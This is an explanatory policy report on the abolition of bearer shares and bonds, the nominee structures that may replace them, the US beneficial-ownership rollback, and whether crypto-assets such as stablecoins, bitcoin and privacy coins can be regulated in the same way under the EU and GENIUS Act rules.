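Holders of bearer shares had bought them legally, and most of these laws eventually took the shares away from anyone who did not come forward. The European Convention on Human Rights protects the peaceful enjoyment of possessions, though it lets states control their use in the public interest. The British government defended its plan in BIS's memorandum, *Small Business Enterprise and Employment Bill European Convention on Human Rights*.

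BIS argued that the law controlled the use of property and did not deprive anyone of it. Holders could keep their shares if they registered them, and would have months of notice before a court cancelled any. BIS also thought cancellation was necessary because the people the law was aimed at would otherwise never register their shares. Registration would end holders' anonymity, and BIS justified this interference with private life by the need to prevent crime and collect tax.

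This is convincing for a holder who read the notice and ignored it, but less so for one who never saw it. The court has to cancel the shares once the company has given notice in the required way, and a company that does not know who holds its shares may have been able to do little more than publish the notice in the *Gazette*. BIS expected compensation to protect holders who were unable to convert their shares, rather than just unwilling. But even they could recover only the shares' face value, any premium the company received when it issued them, and the suspended dividends.

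BIS admitted that the face value might be far below what the shares were worth, but gave several reasons for not paying more. Most of the companies were small and private, so nobody traded their shares and any valuation would be costly and unreliable. The money also had to come from the company, and paying the market price could threaten its survival. BIS considered it fair that other shareholders gained from a cancellation, because they had been willing to hold their shares openly.

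Belgium's auctions partly address the point about valuation. Buyers set the price and supplied the money, so the company did not have to pay for the shares. However, an auction needs bidders, and some Belgian securities remained unsold. Auctions would also have been a drastic remedy in Britain, where selling a typical company's bearer shares would have transferred the whole business to an outsider. The argument about fairness to other shareholders has a similar weakness, since most of the companies in BIS's sample had no registered shareholders to reward.

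Falk came closest to the objection in the Waterside case, where she said a cancellation order involved "effective expropriation". She also relied on the principle that people should not be penalised unless the law is clear, and on the presumption that Parliament wants them to have fair warning. But she used these ideas to interpret the Act, and the only party before her wanted the order. She did not rule on whether cancelling shares for less than their value breaches the Convention.

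## Did owners become identifiable, or did they find other ways to hide?

Bearer shares have largely disappeared from the offshore centres where they used to be popular. The evidence that abolition made secret ownership of companies harder is much weaker, because someone who gives up a bearer certificate can still register the shares in another person's name.

### How far bearer shares declined

The best figures come from the Panama Papers, documents leaked in 2016 from the Panamanian law firm Mossack Fonseca. The firm had created 214,000 shell companies, which are companies with no significant assets, employees or business of their own. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) analysed the documents with newspapers around the world.

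Most coverage was about politicians and celebrities, but in *After the Media Circus, What (If Anything) Have We Learned*, Sharman (2016) pointed out a little-noticed decline in bearer shares. The number of Panamanian companies with bearer shares had fallen from a peak of 6,000 to about 100 by 2015, and the British Virgin Islands, Samoa, the Seychelles, Niue and the Bahamas had all abolished them. Sharman called this a global regulatory success, "at least offshore".

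Some of the Panamanian companies existed because of restrictions elsewhere. When the British Virgin Islands cracked down on bearer shares in 2005, Mossack Fonseca moved its bearer-share clients to Panama, according to ICIJ's *The hunt for bearer shares*. These clients still had bearer shares, so judging the crackdown by the British Virgin Islands alone would overstate its success.

Panama then tightened its own rules. City A.M.'s *Panama papers scandal* dates the change to 2013. It quotes an article from that year on Mossack Fonseca's website, which said that "in practice, Panama will continue to issue bearer shares" because the new system relied on custody. Few clients seem to have wanted them on those terms, since only about 100 of the companies remained two years later.

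The law was only one reason for the decline. Sharman thought that banks had also played a vital part, because they had become reluctant to open accounts for companies whose owners they could rarely identify. Mossack Fonseca was also losing business, forming more than 12,000 companies a year in 2005 and 2006 but only about 4,000 in 2015. Although new companies and existing bearer-share companies are different measures, a two-thirds fall in the first is unlikely to explain a 98 percent fall in the second.

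These figures also describe only one firm, Mossack Fonseca, whose clients may have differed from those of its competitors. According to Sharman, the British Virgin Islands had formed 950,000 companies and had 40 to 45 percent of the world market. This implies a worldwide total of 2.1 to 2.4 million offshore companies, of which Mossack Fonseca had created about a tenth.

Nobody knows how many bearer shares there were to begin with. According to the news report *Panama papers reveal billions hidden* (2016), virtually all of the 380,000 active international business companies in the British Virgin Islands could issue them in 2002. Many may never have done so. In Britain, where the government counted, only 0.04 percent of companies had issued bearer shares.

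A small number of companies could still hold a lot of wealth. According to the same news report, the *Guardian* used the leak to link at least 700 British properties, worth billions of dollars, to offshore companies with bearer shares.

### How owners hid in known cases

Bearer shares were a minor method of hiding ownership in the 106 cases analysed in *Concealment of Beneficial Ownership* (2018), a study by FATF and the Egmont Group. The Egmont Group is an association of financial intelligence units, the national agencies that receive reports of suspicious transactions. According to the group, the cases came from 34 jurisdictions. Shell companies were a key feature of the schemes, and nominees appeared in a large majority of cases. Many nominees were informal "straw men", such as the owner's spouse, child or business associate.

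Most cases also involved a professional intermediary, and the analysts judged about half of these intermediaries to be complicit. Firms that set up and manage companies were the most common and often supplied nominees, but they were less likely to have designed the scheme. Accountants appeared least often but made up the highest proportion of designers and promoters. Lawyers were the most likely of the three to help buy property. Only four intermediaries in the sample had reported their suspicions as FATF's standards require.

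This ranking does not show that abolition worked. The study appeared in 2018, after Britain and many offshore centres had banned bearer shares, so some of the methods it found may have replaced them. Or bearer shares may never have been very common, which would fit the World Bank's earlier figure of about 1 percent of corruption cases.

Known cases could also make nominees look more common, relative to bearer shares, than they were. A spouse who acts as a nominee can confess, and police can seize a professional nominee's files, but an owner who keeps a bearer certificate in a safe may leave no witness or files.

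Ranking bearer shares against shell companies is also misleading, because a bearer share is one way to own a shell company. If a government abolishes bearer shares, the shell company still exists, and its owner needs only to find another way to stay off the register, most obviously by using a nominee.

### Why a nominee's name may identify nobody

Suppose a minister uses bribes to buy a house through a company. The company has issued one bearer certificate, which the minister keeps in a safe. An investigator can find the company's name in the land registry, but the company's records show only that someone holds a bearer share, not who.

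The country then abolishes bearer shares. The minister exchanges the certificate for a registered share in a cousin's name, and the cousin signs a private agreement to follow the minister's instructions. The register now lists a real person and address, but the minister still decides who lives in the house and who gets the money if the company sells it. If the minister later sells the company in secret, the cousin can sign a new agreement with the buyer. The register will not change, so control can pass from one hidden owner to another much as it did with the certificate.

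The investigator is slightly better off, because there is now someone to question. But a plausible name can mislead an investigator in a way that a blank register cannot. The register identifies the minister only if the law requires the company to report the person the cousin holds the shares for, and if someone checks that report.

Britain requires most companies to disclose anyone who controls more than 25 percent of the company. ICIJ's *The fight against offshore crime will be a long campaign* found that some companies provided no information, while others listed shell companies in places such as the Seychelles as their owners. But it quotes an argument for keeping imperfect registers, that bad information "gives you an opening to ask questions and hold someone accountable".

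Some evidence suggests that offshore firms became better at identifying their clients. In 2015 the financial intelligence unit of the British Virgin Islands sent Mossack Fonseca 90 requests and received the names of 89 beneficial owners, according to a *Guardian* article that Sharman cited. This was a great improvement on earlier failures, although it is unclear whether anyone verified the names. The firm sold companies through some 14,000 intermediaries and relied on them to know their customers, so it did not deal directly with most owners.

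Rules were often looser in large onshore economies. Sharman described how the journalist Oliver Bullough set up a British company in nine minutes for £15, with no supporting documents required. The London firm he used had apparently formed 450,000 companies. In Delaware, 285,000 companies shared one address, and nobody had to find out who owned them. Someone who could no longer use bearer shares in the British Virgin Islands could therefore have hidden behind an ordinary registered company in London or Wilmington.

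### Where did the owners go?

An EU tax rule is one of the clearer examples of people finding another way to hide when a government closes one. The Savings Tax Directive of the mid-2000s made banks report interest that EU residents earned abroad, but it applied to individuals, so savers could legally avoid it by holding their accounts through offshore companies. Some did, and according to Sharman, this caused an unintended spike in the number of new companies Mossack Fonseca set up in 2005.

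It is harder to say where former users of bearer shares went. Transparency International's *Panama Papers*, a review of the ten years since the leak, argues that anonymous ownership "hasn't disappeared – it has moved". The move from the British Virgin Islands to Panama and the frequent use of nominees are consistent with this, but they don't show how many people stopped hiding their assets altogether.

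The number of foreign trusts in New Zealand had fallen by more than 75 percent by 2020, after the government made them register, according to Transparency International New Zealand's *Panama Papers*. Some of the people behind these trusts may have moved their assets to another country, while others may have decided that a trust was no longer worth the trouble. New Zealand's figures don't show how many people did each.

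Panama's recent figures are even harder to interpret. ICIJ's *Seven years after the Panama Papers* reports that the government has dissolved hundreds of thousands of companies, mostly for not paying their fees. It also mentions damage to the country's reputation and new duties for law firms as possible reasons for the decline in registrations.

Researchers would ideally measure the effect of abolition by comparing similar countries that did and did not abolish bearer shares. This is difficult because many countries acted under the same international pressure, and owners could move from one country to another. Governments also introduced ownership registers and stricter bank checks at around the same time, so abolition may explain only part of any decline in secret ownership. Even if there was no decline, abolition might have prevented secret ownership from growing.

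### The United States banned bearer shares but not anonymous companies

In the United States, the Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 covered both bearer certificates and the register of owners. Its ban on bearer shares, in the U.S. Code's *Beneficial ownership information reporting requirements*, provides that a company formed under state or Native American tribal law "may not issue a certificate in bearer form" for any interest in the company. Unlike the British law, the ban includes no procedure for certificates that people already hold.

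The rest of the Act created a confidential database of company owners at the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury. Companies had to report the name, date of birth, address and identity document number of each beneficial owner, meaning anyone who exercised substantial control over the company or owned at least 25 percent of it. Under the Act, a nominee for another individual does not count as a beneficial owner, so the company in the example above would have had to report the minister and not just the cousin. Deliberately false reports could lead to a fine of up to $10,000 and two years in prison.

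The company could still have falsely reported the cousin as its owner. But that would have been a false statement to the federal government, which prosecutors could charge even if they could not prove where the minister's money came from.

The reporting rules took effect on 1 January 2024 and covered about 32 million companies. After a series of lawsuits, the Treasury announced in March 2025 that it would stop enforcing the rules against American citizens and companies. Later that month, FinCEN's *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirement Revision and Deadline Extension* (2025) exempted every company formed in the United States. Foreign companies registered to do business there still had to report but could leave out their American owners.

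FinCEN's main argument was cost. It had estimated that preparing the first reports would cost $21.7 billion in labour in the first year, or about $680 for each of the 32 million companies. It also argued that the vast majority of small American businesses were legitimate, and that reports from domestic companies would not be "highly useful" to law enforcement.

The costs were substantial, especially for a business with one owner and nothing to hide. But the database could still have been useful even if most owners were honest, because investigators do not know in advance which companies criminals will use, and criminals can choose any type of company that does not have to report.

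The exemption makes that choice easy. Bisanz, Resnikoff and Barganz (2026) explain in *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons* that it applies to domestic companies regardless of who owns them. If a foreign official registers a British Virgin Islands company to do business in Delaware, that company must report the official, but a new Delaware company formed by the same official has nothing to report. Bisanz and colleagues put the number of companies that still have to report at about 20,000, less than 0.1 percent of the original total.

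The U.S. Treasury made the exemption permanent in August 2026. In its announcement, *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026), Secretary Scott Bessent said the change would remove a burden from millions of law-abiding owners "without compromising our national security". The Treasury also said it would delete the information it had already collected about Americans and domestic companies.

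Twenty states and the District of Columbia sued on 27 October. They argue that FinCEN skipped required legal steps and exceeded its authority by exempting nearly every company Congress meant to cover. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Leads Lawsuit Against Trump Administration Rule* (2026), FinCEN plans to purge the data by February 2027, including records that might be evidence of unsolved crimes. CBS News' *Musk said he'd "look into" a corporate disclosure law* (2026) reported on 20 November that two county prosecutors have also sued to stop FinCEN from deleting roughly 15 million ownership reports.

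The Act remains law, and in October the Supreme Court declined to hear two challenges to it, according to Law360's *Justices Won't Hear Corporate Transparency Act Challenges*. The exemption remains in force while the states' case continues. Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* (2026) says that a victory for the states could restore reporting for domestic companies, but that it is unclear whether FinCEN has begun deleting data.

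These changes left the ban on bearer certificates in place. Quick (2025), in *Bearing Witness to the CTA's Dead(ish) Hand*, describes how Delaware amended its company law to comply, removing a reference to scrip and warrants (certificates that can represent fractions of a share) "in bearer form". He thinks it is unclear how states will enforce the ban, and he expects difficulties for decentralised autonomous organisations (groups that run themselves through blockchain software) that operate through a state-registered company but want their members to stay anonymous.

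A Delaware company therefore cannot issue a bearer share, but it can have a nominee as its registered shareholder without telling the federal government who is behind the nominee. Its bank may still find out, because a separate FinCEN rule requires banks to collect certain ownership information when a company opens an account. FinCEN has said it must revise this rule too. A company that owns a house and never opens an American bank account would avoid the bank's check as well.

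## Does cryptocurrency have the features that made abolition possible?

Governments abolished most bearer securities without finding their holders. Four features of the securities made this possible, and crypto-assets vary widely in how many they share.

### What gave governments leverage

A bearer bond had an issuer that the government could find and penalise. American states and cities stopped issuing bearer bonds once Congress made them more expensive than registered ones. Britain made company officers responsible for getting rid of old bearer shares, although the Waterside Nursery case showed that this worked only if the officers knew about the law.

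Holders also had to come forward to collect their money. Bondholders depended on a paying agent and Austrian savers on their bank, and either could refuse to pay. Refusing payment was less useful against bearer shareholders, who might never need a dividend.

Governments could deal with those shareholders anyway, because a share is worth something only if the company and the courts recognise its owner's rights. A British judge could cancel shares while the certificate was still in the owner's safe. But gold, which South Carolina's side expected tax evaders to buy instead of bonds, would still be valuable to anyone willing to break the law if a government banned it.

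Lawful investors gave up little, because registered securities were a cheap substitute. Registered bonds cost little or no more to administer, and South Carolina could not prove that investors demanded higher interest on them. Foreign investors did not accept the substitute, so Congress let American companies keep selling them bearer bonds on favourable tax terms until 2012.

Governments could convert or cancel the shares of holders who never came forward, so not every feature was essential. But all the assets they abolished had an issuer.

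### How five digital assets compare

Most crypto-assets are entries on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly. The ledger assigns each holding to an address, which works like an account number. Whoever has the matching private key, a secret number, can transfer the holding. Users who keep the key themselves, in a self-hosted wallet, do not need a bank or exchange to approve a transfer.

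A dollar stablecoin is a token that an issuer promises to redeem for one dollar. Under the GENIUS Act, the American stablecoin law of July 2025, licensed issuers must redeem their tokens for a fixed sum and back them with high-quality liquid assets (White House, 2025). A government can therefore penalise the issuer, and the token's value depends on the issuer's promise. But a stablecoin is more like a banknote than a bond in that holders can pay each other for years without redeeming it. Issuers also deal mostly with institutions, so an ordinary user may never contact one.

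A tokenised bond is an ordinary debt whose ownership is recorded on a blockchain. KfW, Germany's state-owned development bank, issued one for €100 million that paid 3.125 percent interest and matured on 10 December 2025, according to Chambers' *Hengeler Mueller advises on KfW's first blockchain-based digital bond*. The technology firm Cashlink kept the register, and DZ Bank was the registered holder on behalf of the investors. The measures that worked against bearer bonds would work here too, but governments have little need for them when a registrar and a bank already keep records.

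Prepaid service credit is money a customer has paid in advance to a company, such as a cloud computing provider. It is already close to registered form, because the company keeps the balance in its own records, can cancel it, and requires the customer to spend it through the company's systems. However, the company may know little about the customer beyond an email address and a payment card, and anyone with the password can spend the balance. A gift-card code is closer to bearer paper, because the first person to enter it gets the value, although the seller can still void it.

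Bitcoin has no issuer and gives its owner no claim on anybody. It has value only because other people will accept it or buy it. The same is true of privacy coins such as Monero, which also conceal the sender, recipient and amount of each payment. People who only want to invest in bitcoin can buy shares in a fund that holds it, and the fund or their broker will report to the tax authorities under their names. Fund shares are a reasonable substitute for an investor, but not for someone who wants to make payments without an intermediary.

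| Asset | Is there an issuer to penalise? | Must the holder come forward to use its value? | Does its value depend on an enforceable claim? | Is there a cheap registered alternative? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bearer bond, for comparison | Yes | Yes, for interest and principal | Yes | Yes, a registered bond |
| Dollar stablecoin | Yes | Only to redeem it, not to spend it | Yes, the promise to redeem | For many payments, a bank balance |
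| Tokenised bond | Yes | Yes, for interest and principal | Yes | Yes; many are already registered in practice |
| Bitcoin | No | No | No | For investors, a fund or an exchange account |
| Privacy coin | No | No | No | Not for someone who wants the privacy |
| Prepaid service credit | Yes | Yes, to the provider | Yes | It is already in an account |

### Why bitcoin is nearly the reverse of a bearer bond

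Someone can sell $1 million of bearer bonds for cash in a hotel room without anyone else learning of the sale, and the bonds could change hands ten more times in secret. But within about six months, the holder has to present a coupon to collect interest, and the paying agent can refuse to pay.

If the seller transfers $1 million of bitcoin instead, anyone can look up the amount, the time and both addresses on the ledger. An investigator can follow every later transfer, and may find a name if the coins reach a regulated exchange. But the buyer never has to present the bitcoin to anyone, and there is no paying agent that a court could order to withhold payment.

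The penalties in TEFRA, the 1982 law, also couldn't be applied to Bitcoin, because it pays no interest that Congress could tax and has no issuer to lose a deduction or owe an excise tax. A government could pressure miners, who run the computers that add transactions to the ledger, but if miners in one country refused a transfer, miners elsewhere could still include it. The White House report describes a similar difficulty with truly decentralised finance, meaning trading and lending software that runs on a blockchain with no company in charge. Such software generally has no administrator and no way to collect customers' details.

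"Wrapping" bitcoin gives it something like an issuer. A custodian or a program locks up the coins, and a token on another blockchain represents them. If a custodian holds the coins, a court could order it not to release them. This resembles the immobilisation of bearer bonds, except that wrapped tokens can keep circulating between anonymous addresses.

### Is cryptocurrency a digital bearer instrument?

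Many people describe cryptocurrency as a digital bearer instrument. The tax scholar David Shakow writes that "a bitcoin is like a bearer instrument", because the ledger does not identify the owner and only the person with the private key can transfer the coin. An owner who loses the key loses the coin, and Shakow thought a quarter of all bitcoins had probably already been lost this way.

Bitcoin resembles a bearer bond in how it is controlled. Holders do not have to prove who they are, and a thief with the key can transfer the coin as easily as the owner can. But a bearer instrument is normally a promise by someone to pay or to recognise the holder's rights, and nobody has made such a promise to the owner of a bitcoin. The effect of loss also differs, because whoever finds a lost bearer bond may be able to cash it, while nobody can use a bitcoin once the only copy of its key is gone.

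A more practical difference is that a seller who hands over a private key can secretly keep a copy, while a seller who hands over a bond certificate no longer has it. The safe method is therefore to move the coin to an address that only the buyer controls. Unlike handing over a certificate, that transfer depends on the computers that maintain the ledger, and it leaves a public record.

The description fits stablecoins better in some ways. The White House report says they "function somewhat like bearer bonds" because people can trade them easily and hold them without identifying themselves. Stablecoins also have an issuer that owes money. But some issuers can freeze tokens in a user's wallet, whereas the issuer of a bearer bond could only refuse payment when someone presented the bond or coupon.

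### Would a blockchain record count as registered form?

This question matters only for crypto-assets that are debt, because TEFRA's penalties apply only to debt. They do not affect bitcoin.

The tax status of stablecoins is uncertain. According to the White House report, courts deciding whether an instrument is debt commonly look for an unconditional promise to pay a fixed sum on demand or on a set date. They also consider other factors, such as whether the instrument pays interest and whether the issuer has enough capital. The report concluded that stablecoins under the GENIUS Act would meet the first test and several of the others, and that they seemed best classified as debt.

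If a stablecoin is debt, an ordinary public blockchain probably does not put it in registered form. The Code of Federal Regulations requires a book entry to identify the owner, and the issuer or its agent must maintain the system. A public blockchain shows an address instead of an owner, and the people who run its computers do not work for the issuer. The regulations do not mention blockchains, so this is an inference from their wording, but the White House report seems to rest on the same reading. It warned that the bearer-bond rules would make stablecoins impractical, partly because American issuers would owe excise tax, which they would not owe on registered debt.

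The excise tax would be hard to calculate because it depends on the years until maturity, and a stablecoin has no maturity date. An issuer might also argue that a token it must redeem on demand falls under the exemption for debt of a year or less. The report suggested that the Treasury consider whether stablecoins could be exempt, without specifying which exemption might apply, but said it would be better for Congress to settle the matter.

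The *Digital Asset PARITY Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, has no provision on registered form or bearer bonds. It would let most users of regulated stablecoins ignore small gains and losses for tax purposes. According to Spidell's *Bipartisan legislation introduced to address taxation of digital assets*, its sponsors introduced it on 19 May, and many tax commentators consider it the bill most likely to resolve crypto tax questions.

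An issuer could design a tokenised bond to qualify by appointing a registrar to record who owns each address and allowing transfers only between recorded addresses. The registrar would do the same job as the bank that recorded investors' interests in a town's bond in the Internal Revenue Service's 1982 example.

The issuer would also have to deal with private sales of keys, because a bond does not count as registered if its owner can transfer it outside the permitted methods. A loan contract described in the IRS's *Private Letter Ruling 201806007* (2018) suggests a solution, because it gave a new owner no effective right to principal or interest until the transfer was in the register. Under similar terms, someone who bought only the key to a tokenised bond would control the token but have no right to payment.

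In 2017 the Treasury proposed to accept paperless book-entry systems run by a clearing organisation, as well as those run by the issuer or its agent, according to Paul Hastings' *Treasury Issues New Guidance on Registration Required Obligations and Registered Form Rules*. This would help a bond on a clearing organisation's blockchain, but not one on a blockchain that nobody is responsible for.

### New protection for buyers of tokens

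Tax law and FATF's standards discourage anonymous ownership, but American commercial law has begun to protect buyers of tokens much as courts once protected buyers of bearer bonds. The new rules, in Article 12 of the Uniform Commercial Code, cover "controllable electronic records", which include cryptocurrencies, non-fungible tokens and electronic promissory notes, according to Morgan Lewis' *New York Enacts 2022 UCC Amendments Creating New Regime for Digital Assets* (2025).

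Under Article 12, a buyer who obtains control of such a record for value, in good faith and without notice of a property claim takes it free of other people's property claims. Control broadly means the exclusive power to transfer the record and to keep others from using it. Cahill's *Code Meets Code* (2026) explains that people can share control through a multi-signature wallet, which needs more than one key to approve a transfer, or have control through another person. Article 12 lets people identify themselves as having control by a cryptographic key instead of a name, while the tax definition of registered form requires a record of the owner.

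Suppose a hacker steals ten bitcoin and sells them at the market price to a dealer who suspects nothing. The victim can trace the coins to the dealer's address and may learn the dealer's name, but the dealer can keep the coins. The Supreme Court applied much the same rule to the railroad bonds that a burglar took from Lardner's safe in 1859. But the public ledger could now make good faith harder to establish. A dealer whose own tracing software had flagged the coins as stolen would have trouble claiming it had no notice of the theft.

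Morgan Lewis' *New York Adopts 2022 UCC Amendments* (2026) points out that this protection covers claims to the token but not claims to whatever the token represents. Someone who buys a token linked to a house can still face other people's claims to the house. The amendments also leave tax and anti-money-laundering law unchanged, as Wolters Kluwer notes.

The rules took effect in New York on 3 June 2026. In December 2025, Morgan Lewis counted 32 other states and the District of Columbia that had enacted them. A month later, Carter Ledyard & Milburn's *Enactment of the Digital Assets Amendments* (2026) counted 33 others and the District. Several states had not adopted them by June, so a buyer's protection may depend on which state's law applies.

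Germany has allowed electronic bearer bonds since 2021, but they are less anonymous than their name suggests. According to White & Case's *Act on the introduction of electronic securities (eWpG)* (2024), an entry in an electronic register replaces the certificate and generally has the same legal effect. The holder is whoever the register lists. If an investor holds the bond individually on a crypto securities register, the entry shows a unique identifier instead of a name, but the registrar must give supervisors and police the holder's identity and address when they need them for their duties. The registrar can also change the entry on the instructions of someone authorised by a court or an enforceable administrative order.

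These bonds are therefore more like the French "bearer" shares that FATF accepts than like paper that passes from hand to hand. The German act originally covered only bearer bonds, and *Electronic securities* (2022), by the financial regulator BaFin, still said that companies could not issue electronic shares. Germany has since widened the law. According to ONINO, a company that sells tokenisation services, companies can now issue electronic bearer shares on central registers, which securities depositories or licensed custodians operate, but shares on a crypto securities register must be registered shares.

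### Tracing and freezing

Tracing and freezing come apart more often with crypto-assets than with bank accounts, where the same institution knows the customer and controls the balance.

| Asset | Can investigators trace it? | Who can freeze it? |
|---|---|---|
| Dollar stablecoin | Transfers are public; an exchange or issuer may know some names | The issuer, if the token's software allows it |
| Tokenised bond | Yes, if a registrar or custodian records the owner | The registrar or custodian; the issuer can also withhold payment |
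| Bitcoin | Transfers are public; an exchange may know some names | An intermediary that holds the key |
| Privacy coin | The ledger conceals transfers; an exchange may have records | An intermediary that holds the key |
| Prepaid service credit | Yes, as far as the provider knows its customer | The provider |

Article 12 makes speed more important, because a theft victim who wants the tokens back needs someone to freeze them before an honest buyer acquires them. A stablecoin's issuer may be able to freeze tokens wherever they are, but a victim of bitcoin theft has to hope that the thief sends the coins to an exchange that will cooperate. Once an honest buyer has the coins, tracing can still help find the thief, but the victim may have no right to recover them.

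If the bitcoin is in a self-hosted wallet, the authorities need the key. Police may find it on a computer or a piece of paper, just as they might once have found a bond in a safe. A court can also order the holder to hand over the key and punish them for refusing, but only if it knows who they are and can reach them.

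## Which laws now apply the same approach to crypto-assets?

Governments cannot control a self-hosted wallet directly, so most new crypto laws regulate businesses instead, such as exchanges that hold coins for customers and companies that issue stablecoins. The European Union has gone furthest in treating anonymous crypto accounts and bearer shares as a single problem, and covers both in the same article of one law.

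### The European Union's rules on anonymous accounts

From 10 July 2027, Article 79 of the European Union's anti-money-laundering law, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2024), bars banks, other financial institutions and crypto-asset service providers (mainly exchanges and firms that hold crypto for customers) in every member state from keeping anonymous accounts. The ban covers payment accounts, safe-deposit boxes, crypto accounts and savings passbooks like the ones Austria phased out from 2000. It also covers any account that lets customers hide their identity or make transactions harder to follow, "including through anonymity-enhancing coins" (privacy coins such as Monero).

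Customers keep what is in an existing anonymous account, but the institution must check who they are before anyone uses it. Austria treated its passbooks in much the same way.

The ban applies only to institutions. Someone in Paris can still own Monero, keep the key on a laptop and send coins to a friend's self-hosted wallet, because no institution keeps an account for either of them. But from July 2027 they will probably be unable to hold Monero at a European exchange or send it from an account there. Article 79 does not list the coins it covers, so there is some doubt about whether it covers coins such as Zcash, which conceal a payment only if the user chooses.

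The same law takes a similar approach to cash. Businesses may not make or accept cash payments of more than €10,000 for goods or services, but private individuals can still pay each other any amount in cash. Banks that process card payments for shops must also refuse anonymous prepaid cards issued outside the EU, unless the European Commission's technical standards allow them because they are low-risk.

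Article 79 bars companies from issuing bearer shares and gives them until 10 July 2029 to convert existing ones into registered shares, immobilise them or deposit them with a financial institution. After that date, holders of any remaining bearer shares lose their votes and dividends until the shares comply. If the shares do not comply by 10 July 2030, the law cancels them and the company's share capital falls by the same amount. Listed companies are exempt, as are companies whose shares exist only in a central depository or in electronic form.

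This resembles the British procedure of 2015 but gives holders much longer. Article 79 does not mention a court order or compensation, so any protection for people who miss the deadline would have to come from other law. Privacy coins in self-hosted wallets face no similar deadline, since no company or court can cancel them.

People have lawful reasons to want privacy coins. For example, an employer that pays a salary in bitcoin can see on the public ledger where the employee's coins go next. The regulation's introduction justifies stricter rules on the grounds that criminals keep finding new ways to hide and move money, and that crypto businesses are well placed to detect this. That is a good reason for an exchange to know its customers, but a weaker reason to refuse privacy coins to a customer who is happy to identify themselves to the exchange and does not want their employer to see their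 spending. The drawback of allowing privacy coins is that the exchange could not follow them after the customer withdrew them.

Some exchanges dropped privacy coins well before the European ban. Binance, the world's largest exchange, stopped trading Monero in February 2024, and Kraken removed it for customers in the European Economic Area later that year. Some governments also restrict these coins. FATF's seventh update on crypto regulation (2026) reported that countries with partial bans on crypto often allow limited trading but restrict riskier products, including privacy coins.

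These withdrawals make privacy coins harder to buy with ordinary money and harder to sell. Owners can still pay each other with the coins, and Monero still trades on other platforms. The withdrawals also don't show whether criminals gave up privacy coins or just bought them elsewhere.

### The American condition on stablecoin issuers

The United States concentrated on freezing assets. Under the *GENIUS Act* (2025), a licensed company may issue payment stablecoins only if it has the technology to comply with any "lawful order" and will comply. The Act defines a lawful order as a final and valid order under federal law, from a court or an authorised federal agency, that requires the issuer to seize, freeze, burn or prevent the transfer of its stablecoins. Burning a token destroys it, and the issuer can then create a replacement and give it to the authorities or a victim.

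An order must identify the tokens or accounts with "reasonable particularity" and be open by law to review or appeal. Issuers must also be able to block, freeze and reject transactions that violate federal or state law. The Act takes effect on 18 January 2027, or 120 days after federal regulators issue final rules if that is earlier.

An issuer can freeze a stablecoin because it runs on a smart contract, a program on the blockchain that carries out transfers. The issuer can include a list in this program of addresses that may not send or receive the token. If a thief steals $1 million of stablecoins and moves them to a self-hosted wallet, the issuer can add the wallet's address to the list. The program then rejects any attempt to transfer the tokens, even though the thief still has the key.

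In *The GENIUS Act and Financial Crimes Compliance*, the law firm Steptoe interprets the duty as covering tokens held by people, such as thieves, who have no relationship with the issuer, including tokens in self-hosted wallets.

Foreign issuers cannot easily avoid the condition, because exchanges and other crypto businesses may not offer a foreign company's stablecoin in the United States unless that company can and will comply with lawful orders. From July 2028, these businesses also may not sell Americans stablecoins from unlicensed issuers, except foreign issuers that qualify under a separate section of the Act. Anyone who knowingly takes part in issuing an unlicensed stablecoin in the United States faces a fine of up to $1 million for each violation, up to five years in prison, or both.

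In 2026 the Treasury proposed rules to implement the condition on foreign issuers. O'Donoghue reports in *Foreign stablecoins face new US compliance hurdle under GENIUS Act proposal* that the Treasury was also considering whether trading platforms should verify that a token's smart contract contains working functions to seize, freeze and burn it. Such a check would be useful because a platform can examine the contract before listing the token instead of relying on the issuer's promise.

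Congress exempted two kinds of transactions from the section on who may issue and sell stablecoins. One is a transfer between two individuals who act for their own lawful purposes without an intermediary, and the other is a transaction through a wallet that lets people keep their own crypto. These exemptions do not prevent an issuer from freezing tokens in someone's own wallet.

The GENIUS Act and TEFRA, the 1982 law on bearer bonds, both put pressure on issuers instead of holders. But TEFRA only made bearer bonds more expensive to issue, whereas the GENIUS Act bans issuing a payment stablecoin in the United States without the ability to freeze it. The two laws also had different aims. TEFRA required a record of each bond's owner so that the tax authorities could trace income, but gave the government no new way to freeze bonds. The GENIUS Act requires issuers to identify their own customers,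 but nobody has to keep a register of everyone who later holds the tokens.

| | TEFRA, for bearer bonds | GENIUS Act, for stablecoins | Article 79, for crypto accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to act? | Mainly issuers | Issuers, and businesses that sell stablecoins | Exchanges and other institutions |
| What does the law seek? | A record of each owner | The ability to freeze tokens | Identified customers and traceable transactions |
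| Is the anonymous or unfreezable form illegal? | No, but issuing it costs more | Yes, to issue a payment stablecoin without the ability to freeze it | Yes, for an institution to keep such an account |
| What can people still hold anonymously? | Bonds issued before the deadline | Stablecoins in self-hosted wallets, though issuers can freeze them | Crypto-assets in self-hosted wallets |

The American condition probably cost large issuers little to meet. FATF found that some legitimate issuers could already freeze or burn tokens when the authorities asked. Congress made this existing practice compulsory, whereas TEFRA had forced cities to change how they borrowed.

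An issuer that can freeze a criminal's tokens can also freeze an innocent person's by mistake or under political pressure. The Act protects against this mainly by requiring a specific order and a right of review. However, an anonymous holder may have to identify themselves to challenge a freeze, and may be unable to use the money in the meantime.

The Act's definition of a lawful order covers only orders under federal law, so a theft victim who sues under state property law may need another legal basis to make an issuer freeze the stolen tokens.

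### FATF's standards for crypto businesses

FATF extended Recommendation 15, its standard on new technologies, to crypto-assets in October 2018 and adopted detailed requirements in June 2019. Countries must assess the risks of crypto, license or register crypto businesses, supervise them, and punish those that break the rules. A country may also ban crypto businesses, as long as it enforces the ban.

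Crypto businesses must follow the "Travel Rule", which FATF adapted from its standard for bank transfers. When a customer of one exchange sends coins to a customer of another, the first exchange must give the second information about the sender and recipient, and both exchanges must keep it. Investigators can get the names behind the two addresses from either exchange.

Many countries have adopted the rules without enforcing them much. By April 2026, FATF had assessed 149 jurisdictions against Recommendation 15 and found one fully compliant, 51 largely compliant, 64 partially compliant and 33 non-compliant. As of April 2025, only 40 of 138 had been largely compliant, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

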